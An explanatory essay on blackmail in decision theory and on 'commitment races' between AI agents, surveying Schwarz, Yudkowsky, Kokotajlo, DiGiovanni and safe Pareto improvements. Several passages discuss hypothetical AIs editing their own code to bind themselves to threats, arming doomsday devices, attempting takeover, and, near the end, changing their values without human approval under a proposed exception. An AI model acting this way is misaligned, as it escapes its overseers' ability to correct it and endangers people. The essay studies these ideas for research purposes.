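Whether the possibility of being a simulation leads a CDT agent to refuse depends on the stakes. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the original, and expects the original to pay if asked. Refusing then gives it a one-half chance of saving D and a one-half chance of losing an extra H − D. In the virus case, the expected saving is $50 million and the expected loss is $25 million, so it refuses. In Mechanical Blackmail, the expected saving is $500 and the expected loss is $499,500, so it pays. The possibility of being a simulation therefore can't be the general reason for refusing, and Schwarz is in any case sure that he is the real version of himself.

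The remaining argument is the one from averages. Schwarz agrees that selfish FDT agents may do better over a lifetime, because they face blackmail less often. He denies that this settles which choice is rational once the blackmail has happened, and would rather compare theories by how well they do in a given situation, however it came about. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. That seems correct, since the two sides agree on the payoffs and probabilities and disagree about whether to count the cases in which no letter arrives.

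### Pride as an alternative

Schwarz also thinks it is simpler to build an agent that resists blackmail by keeping CDT and changing what the agent wants. If the agent is so proud that it would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit, CDT recommends refusing. The blackmailer can predict this and has no reason to make the threat.

Pride makes an agent refuse in Mechanical Blackmail only if the agent dislikes submitting by more than the equivalent of $999,000. Such an agent also refuses when the error rate is 0.002, even though paying would cost it less money on average. The agent must also have pride from the start, because a CDT agent without it, facing Retro Blackmail, would turn it down for the same reason that it turns down the patch. The proposal is therefore advice for whoever designs the agent, as Schwarz presents it.

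James objected that changing the agent's goals to get the right behaviour blurs the line between goals and strategies, and removes the standard for judging a decision theory. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, on the reference site Arbital, similarly emphasises that an agent's refusal to give in to blackmail should follow from a general way of evaluating decisions, not from a special case in its code. Schwarz's proposal is still plausible as a description of people. In 2023 he added that real people care about integrity and about punishing those who make unfair offers, which may explain much of their resistance without any new decision theory.

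The 2022 post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* challenges the claim that FDT agents do better overall. In "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon puts $1 million in the closed box only for people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. FDT and CDT agents both take both boxes in the new game, but FDT agents leave with $1,000 and CDT agents with $1,001,000. A blackmailer could likewise hurt people because they are the sort who refuse to pay.

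Yudkowsky and Soares had already conceded that one problem can punish agents for choosing rationally in another. They claimed only that FDT does at least as well in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in the problem at hand. They had no formal definition of fairness, and Schwarz sees no reason why his demon is less fair than Newcomb's predictor. One commenter replied that people reward trustworthy characters all the time, while vengeful demons are rare. That's a reasonable guess about human life, but it means the advantage of refusing depends on which agents one is likely to meet.

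### What nobody had proved

An FDT agent has to consider what would follow if its decision function gave a different output from the one it actually gives. The function is mathematical, so this is like asking what else would be different if 7 + 5 were 13. Statements about what would follow are called logical counterfactuals, and neither paper has a satisfactory theory of them.

Schwarz doubts that one exists. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. By the same reasoning, if an FDT agent that refuses to pay had paid, it would have lost $1,000 and also lost nothing. Soares and Fallenstein found the same fault in their proof search. Given an agent that always picks the worst of three options, the search can prove that the agent doesn't pick the middle one, conclude that picking it would lead to the best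 outcome, and recommend it. The search avoids this mistake when it evaluates its own choice, but they weren't convinced that it captures what "would happen" means.

The argument is also harder to apply when predictions are rough. Two copies of a program give the same output, but a blackmailer usually has only an approximate model of her target, so someone needs to specify how much her prediction would change if the target's decision changed. *Cheating Death in Damascus* leaves this measure of similarity to future work. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* concedes that there is still no exact algorithm for the logical counterfactual, but argues that philosophers have often taken causal counterfactuals for granted in the same way.

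No one proved that agents who reason like this would end up in an equilibrium without blackmail, where no threatener gains by starting and no target gains by giving in. In all of these cases, the blackmailer is a fixed mechanism that responds to a prediction. A blackmailer who is also a logical decision theorist can choose her policy based on how the target would respond to it. In the LessWrong post *The Blackmail Equation*, a baron successfully blackmails a countess because she treats his decision as a fixed fact, while he treats hers as a response to his. They can't both treat the other's decision as a response to their own.

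Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, which they credit to Slepnev (2011), where the better predictor is in the countess's position. Two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A human who has heard that the opponent is a powerful predictor writes 9. The opponent, running the proof-based procedure, foresees this and writes 1.

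The error-rate rule has a similar gap because it takes the blackmailer's error rate as given. If she deliberately targeted 0.2% of refusers in Mechanical Blackmail, paying would become the cheaper policy, and if everyone then paid, her program would never publish anything. Her targets could adopt a policy of refusing anyone who makes errors on purpose, but the rule can't determine which side would back down.

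## Commitment races, 2019 to 2026

A target can commit to never giving in to threats, and a threatener can commit to punishing anyone who refuses. Each gains if the other learns of the commitment in time to give way, but both lose if neither gives way. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that situations like this push agents to commit as early as possible, before they have thought carefully about which commitments to make. He held his claims weakly at first, but by September 2020 he ranked the problem among the most important he knew of.

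### Why it pays to commit first

Kokotajlo's argument is about consequentialists, by which he means agents that weigh only the expected consequences of their acts and ignore how their present options came about. He calls them bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves because yielding has better consequences once the threat exists. Concern for reputation usually limits this behavior, since a child who hands over lunch money today can expect the bully back tomorrow. Kokotajlo thinks this concern may not be enough when the stakes are very high.

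In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If both are consequentialists, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash. Similarly, a potential victim is safe if she commits to refusing before the bully commits to the threat.

An agent moves first in a commitment race if it commits before learning what the other has committed to, even if it lives a thousand years later. Each agent learns about the other in its own order, makes choices along the way, and yields only to commitments it already knows about, so agents that only predict each other can still race. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit first is especially strong for them, because they can't bluff and because the longer an agent thinks about the others, the more likely it is to work out a commitment that it will then yield to. It could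 protect itself by becoming updateless, which is like making many commitments at once, but it would have to decide how much to think before doing so.

One commenter objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it, and that the other side can refuse to learn. In a game of chicken, for example, a blindfolded driver won't be intimidated by an opponent who has removed the steering wheel. Kokotajlo answered that the drivers could still crash if each guessed wrongly about what the other would do.

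He also replied to three objections in the post. The first is that intelligent agents would see the disaster coming and choose better commitments. He answered that they have a reason to commit before they become that wise. He gave the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. It would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to the threat.

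The second objection is that people seldom make brutal threats or fight destructive battles. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could bind itself by editing its own code, that others might find its commitments easier to believe, and that some AIs would be hard to retaliate against. People also do these things more often where nobody is in charge. The third objection is that an AI foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for other bad arguments too, and so be harmless. He hoped this was true but didn't want to count on it.

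### Two ideas of fairness

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each think briefly about commitment races, then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in an all-out war that neither wanted.

For example, suppose the possible deals fill the quadrilateral whose corners are (0, 0), (12, 0), (6, 10) and (0, 10), where the first number is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's. If the agents don't agree, both get 0.

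The Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two payoffs. B can have the full 10 until A's payoff x reaches 6. After that, B's payoff falls along the line 20 − 5x/3. The product x(20 − 5x/3) is highest at x = 6, so the solution is (6, 10). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same fraction of the most they could get, which is 12 for A and 10 for B. That fraction is two-thirds, which gives (8, 6.67).

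If A insists on 8 and B insists on 10, no deal is possible, because B can get at most 6.67 when A gets 8. Both end up with 0, although either solution would have given each of them at least 6. A war would leave them with even less. If A had adopted the Nash solution and B the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A would have asked for only 6 and B for only 6.67, and there would have been no conflict. A difference in standards leads to a fight only when each standard favours the agent that holds it, and an agent that commits early may have no way of knowing whether this is the case.

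### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose he and another player have $10 to divide, and the other player demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if he refuses. Yudkowsky considers $5 fair, so he would accept with a probability just under 5/6. The demander then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, and gains nothing by asking for more than a fair share. Yudkowsky expects about $4 × 5/6 = $3.33, whereas he would get nothing if he always refused. Committing earlier doesn't help the demander, because the probability that Yudkowsky accepts depends only on the size of the demand.

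The same rule would help A and B. If B demands 10 and A thinks B's fair share is 6.67, A accepts with probability just under two-thirds. B's expected payoff is then no more than 6.67, and A's is about 4.

An agent that follows the rule loses more when a failed deal does serious damage. Suppose a driver in Chicken gets 5 for daring while the other swerves, the one who swerves gets −1, and each gets −100 in a crash. If they flipped a coin to decide who swerves, each would expect 2. To keep a committed darer's expected payoff below 2, the other driver can swerve at most about 97% of the time. That driver then expects roughly −4, compared with −1 for always swerving, and if the darer can't turn, about 3% of these meetings end in a crash.

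Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky's reasoning but pointed out that it wasn't consequentialist in the sense he had meant. He was worried about AIs that reason in the ways textbooks recommend, such as using CDT or EDT, or giving the best response to whatever the opponent does.

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, was less sure that a good solution exists even in principle. He had been thinking about the problem since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory. He thought the best available strategy might be to race as cleverly as possible. Yudkowsky conceded he couldn't resolve a basic structural issue, and said he had only been describing what a solution should look like.

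### If the other side reasons the same way

Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that committing to fair demands solves the problem only if one of two assumptions holds. The first is that your opponent will choose the best response to your policy. They may refuse to, for the same reason you don't adjust your policy to theirs, which is to avoid being exploited. The second is that nearly all capable agents will independently settle on the fair policy. This seems to require that they reason in nearly the same way, and even agents with the same decision theory can model a situation differently or notice different evidence.

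A demander who commits before knowing whom it will face has to guess how others will respond. Suppose a fraction r of them yield to any commitment, the rest follow Yudkowsky's rule, and everyone accepts an even split of $5 each. Demanding $9 earns an average of 9r from those who yield and just under 5(1 − r) from the rest, for a total above $5 unless r is tiny. If the rest agreed half the time instead of just under 5/9 of the time, demanding $9 would still earn more than $5 when r is above 1/9. If they always refused, r would have to be above 5/9. So a few agents who yield can make aggressive demands worthwhile, and the others can prevent this only by refusing more often, which lowers their own earnings.

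Updatelessness doesn't remove the difficulty. DiGiovanni points out that two updateless agents who ignore each other's demands are back to playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves, and each will refuse to swerve if it is confident enough that the other will.

Martín Soto, another researcher, objected in the comments that an opponent could check what you consider fair and punish you for how far it is from their own standard, which would give you a reason to adopt theirs. Yudkowsky denied that smart agents would play a game in which the more sophisticated player wins. He would refuse every offer below $9 from anyone who did, however sophisticated they were. Soto replied that refusing to reward sophistication is itself a standard of fairness, and asked why most superintelligences would share it. When Yudkowsky refuses, both he and the stubborn opponent lose out.

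DiGiovanni, in *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), explains how even agents that can make conditional commitments might clash. In his example, Alice and Bob are AIs that bargain through programs. Bob could avoid a clash by reading Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice can expect that anyone who reads her program is probably willing to adjust to it, so she has a reason to make it demand more from those who do. If Bob foresees this, he may prefer to commit without looking. He could instead write a program that lowers its demands whenever they conflict with hers, but she can make her program demand more from programs like that too.

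In 2023 DiGiovanni wrote that smart agents would probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. He doesn't conclude that a clash is inevitable or rational, and he is wary of the term "commitment race" because of its other associations. Much depends on how well agents can predict each other. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) sets out to evaluate that ability.

### Kokotajlo's later view

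In the same comment thread, Kokotajlo later took a more hopeful view. He suggested that an agent could have a firm rule against letting others exploit it, and could avoid thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it understood bargaining better. Bullying is also worthwhile only if enough of the other agents are consequentialists, and he expects most agents to start out with evolved or learned defences against exploitation. Once they understand commitment races, they have a reason to move further from consequentialism.

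DiGiovanni objected that a rule against exploitation doesn't protect an agent from others who have already committed to hurting anyone who refuses. Kokotajlo agreed that an agent following the rule could suffer without being exploited. DiGiovanni thought such commitments would probably be rare.

Dai doubted that AIs would handle threats well if they learned how from people. He noted that governments often negotiate with terrorists and that many people give in to empty threats of hell. Kokotajlo answered that most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it. This is encouraging for AIs that share a world and can set up something like a government, but less relevant to agents that never meet. Kokotajlo still treated the problem as one of his main priorities.

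### An easy solution, withdrawn within days

The April 2025 LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) argues that agents can take as long as they like to decide what to commit to, provided they don't simulate the other side first. Refusing to simulate is again a blindfold, because these agents have no other way of seeing each other.

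The post also proposes commitments that do limited damage when they overlap. Suppose both sides claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each cut triggers another until both sides have 47%. In general, if both claim d%, with d > 50, each ends up with (200 − 3d)%. Two claims of 60% leave each side with 20%, and two claims of two-thirds leave nothing, so the arrangement works well only for small disagreements.

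On 13 April the post's author became less certain of the solution, because an agent deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but three days later reported a potentially fatal flaw involving agents that make themselves as unable to negotiate as a rock with an ultimatum painted on it.

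Suppose you refuse all unfair ultimatums except those from agents that turned themselves into rocks before they could learn of the exception. The exception seems worth adding, because it avoids some damaging fights and can't encourage anyone to become a rock, since it covers only agents that didn't know about it. But if everyone adds it, an agent that becomes a rock without first checking how others will respond gets what it demands, so agents again have a reason to race to commit first.

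A commenter had argued that refusing a rock's ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If most rocks used to be scheming agents, others will learn to be suspicious of all rocks. The post's author came to think this might be a better account, though it requires the schemer to predict at least roughly how others will respond. In a comment on DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), the post's author returned to the pie arrangement but no longer believed the rest of the post.

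### Making commitments wait

A different remedy is to delay the moment when commitments become binding. In the Boomerang protocol, the steering wheel comes back to the driver, who has one last chance to catch it. Everyone commits through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, under three rules:

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed waiting period.
2. Before the period ends, its owner submits a final decision to keep or cancel it, in a scrambled form that nobody else can read. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the owner has a reason to keep it secret.
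3. A final decision can depend on somebody else's only if the other commitment becomes binding earlier.

Suppose Alice and Bob are driving towards each other. Alice commits to not swerving, and a second later Bob does the same, before he has seen her commitment. Without the waiting period, they would crash and each get −100. Under the protocol, Bob can cancel his commitment if Alice doesn't cancel hers. She keeps her commitment and gets 10, while he swerves and gets −20. An additional rule lets Alice make her decision depend on a later offer from Bob, if he allows it. He could offer to declare her the braver driver and pay her 1 if they both stop. She would then get 11, and he would get −1.

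Bob could still refuse to cancel and hope that Alice backs down. The protocol also does nothing about commitments that agents make outside the shared system, so it works only if nearly everyone uses it. It can't be used against purely acausal blackmail, because the two sides have no shared system to publish on.

### Making conflict less destructive

Safe Pareto improvements change what happens when the agents' demands clash, without changing the demands themselves. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and no side worse off. It is "safe" if this holds whatever bargaining strategies the agents started with. The idea comes from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) sets out a plan for studying it.

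In one of the agenda's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could add a clause saying that, if the other has a similar clause and their demands clash, both will try to take over without using the device. Their demands would stay the same and they would still fight, but the fight would be less destructive. They could go further and agree to honour the result of a simulated war.

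A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. An agent gives its successor a goal that it didn't care about before, so that threateners will target this goal instead of the original ones. The successor must be just as likely to give in to the new threat as to an ordinary one, and the threatener must lose slightly less by carrying it out. In the formula for a threatener's expected result, qD − (1 − q)c, the chance q that the target gives in and the demand D stay the same, while the threatener's loss c falls. The threatener therefore prefers the new threat, and if the target refuses, the original agent loses nothing it valued. The reduction in c has to be small, because a large one would make more threats worth making.

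Each side also needs a reason to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows that, under certain assumptions about what agents believe, each would choose a version of this on its own. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of the result, each side is then sure of getting at least as much as in its least preferred efficient deal. In the example of A and B, the efficient deals run from (6, 10) to (12, 0), so A is sure of 6 but B only of 0. For B, that is no better than walking away, though it is better than a war. The summary's claims about how plausible the assumptions are were softened in July 2026.

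Agents may demand more once conflict is less harmful. DiGiovanni raised this risk in 2023 against a related proposal by Yudkowsky, in which two sides that disagree make a series of counteroffers. Each one is worse for the side making it and slightly worse for the other, such as (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98), until they meet. Neither side gains by starting with a larger demand. But suppose an AI called Clippy expects its opponent, Friendly, to back down when real conflict is possible. Clippy may refuse to use the procedure, because Friendly could demand more once that danger is gone. Friendly could promise not to, but Clippy would need to verify what Friendly would have demanded otherwise. Two agents might also insist on different improvements and then have to bargain over those.

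The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without help, as long as nobody rules them out too early. A developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. This precaution is sensible, but it would also stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal when it couldn't reach a human. The Center suggests an exception for that case in its agenda.
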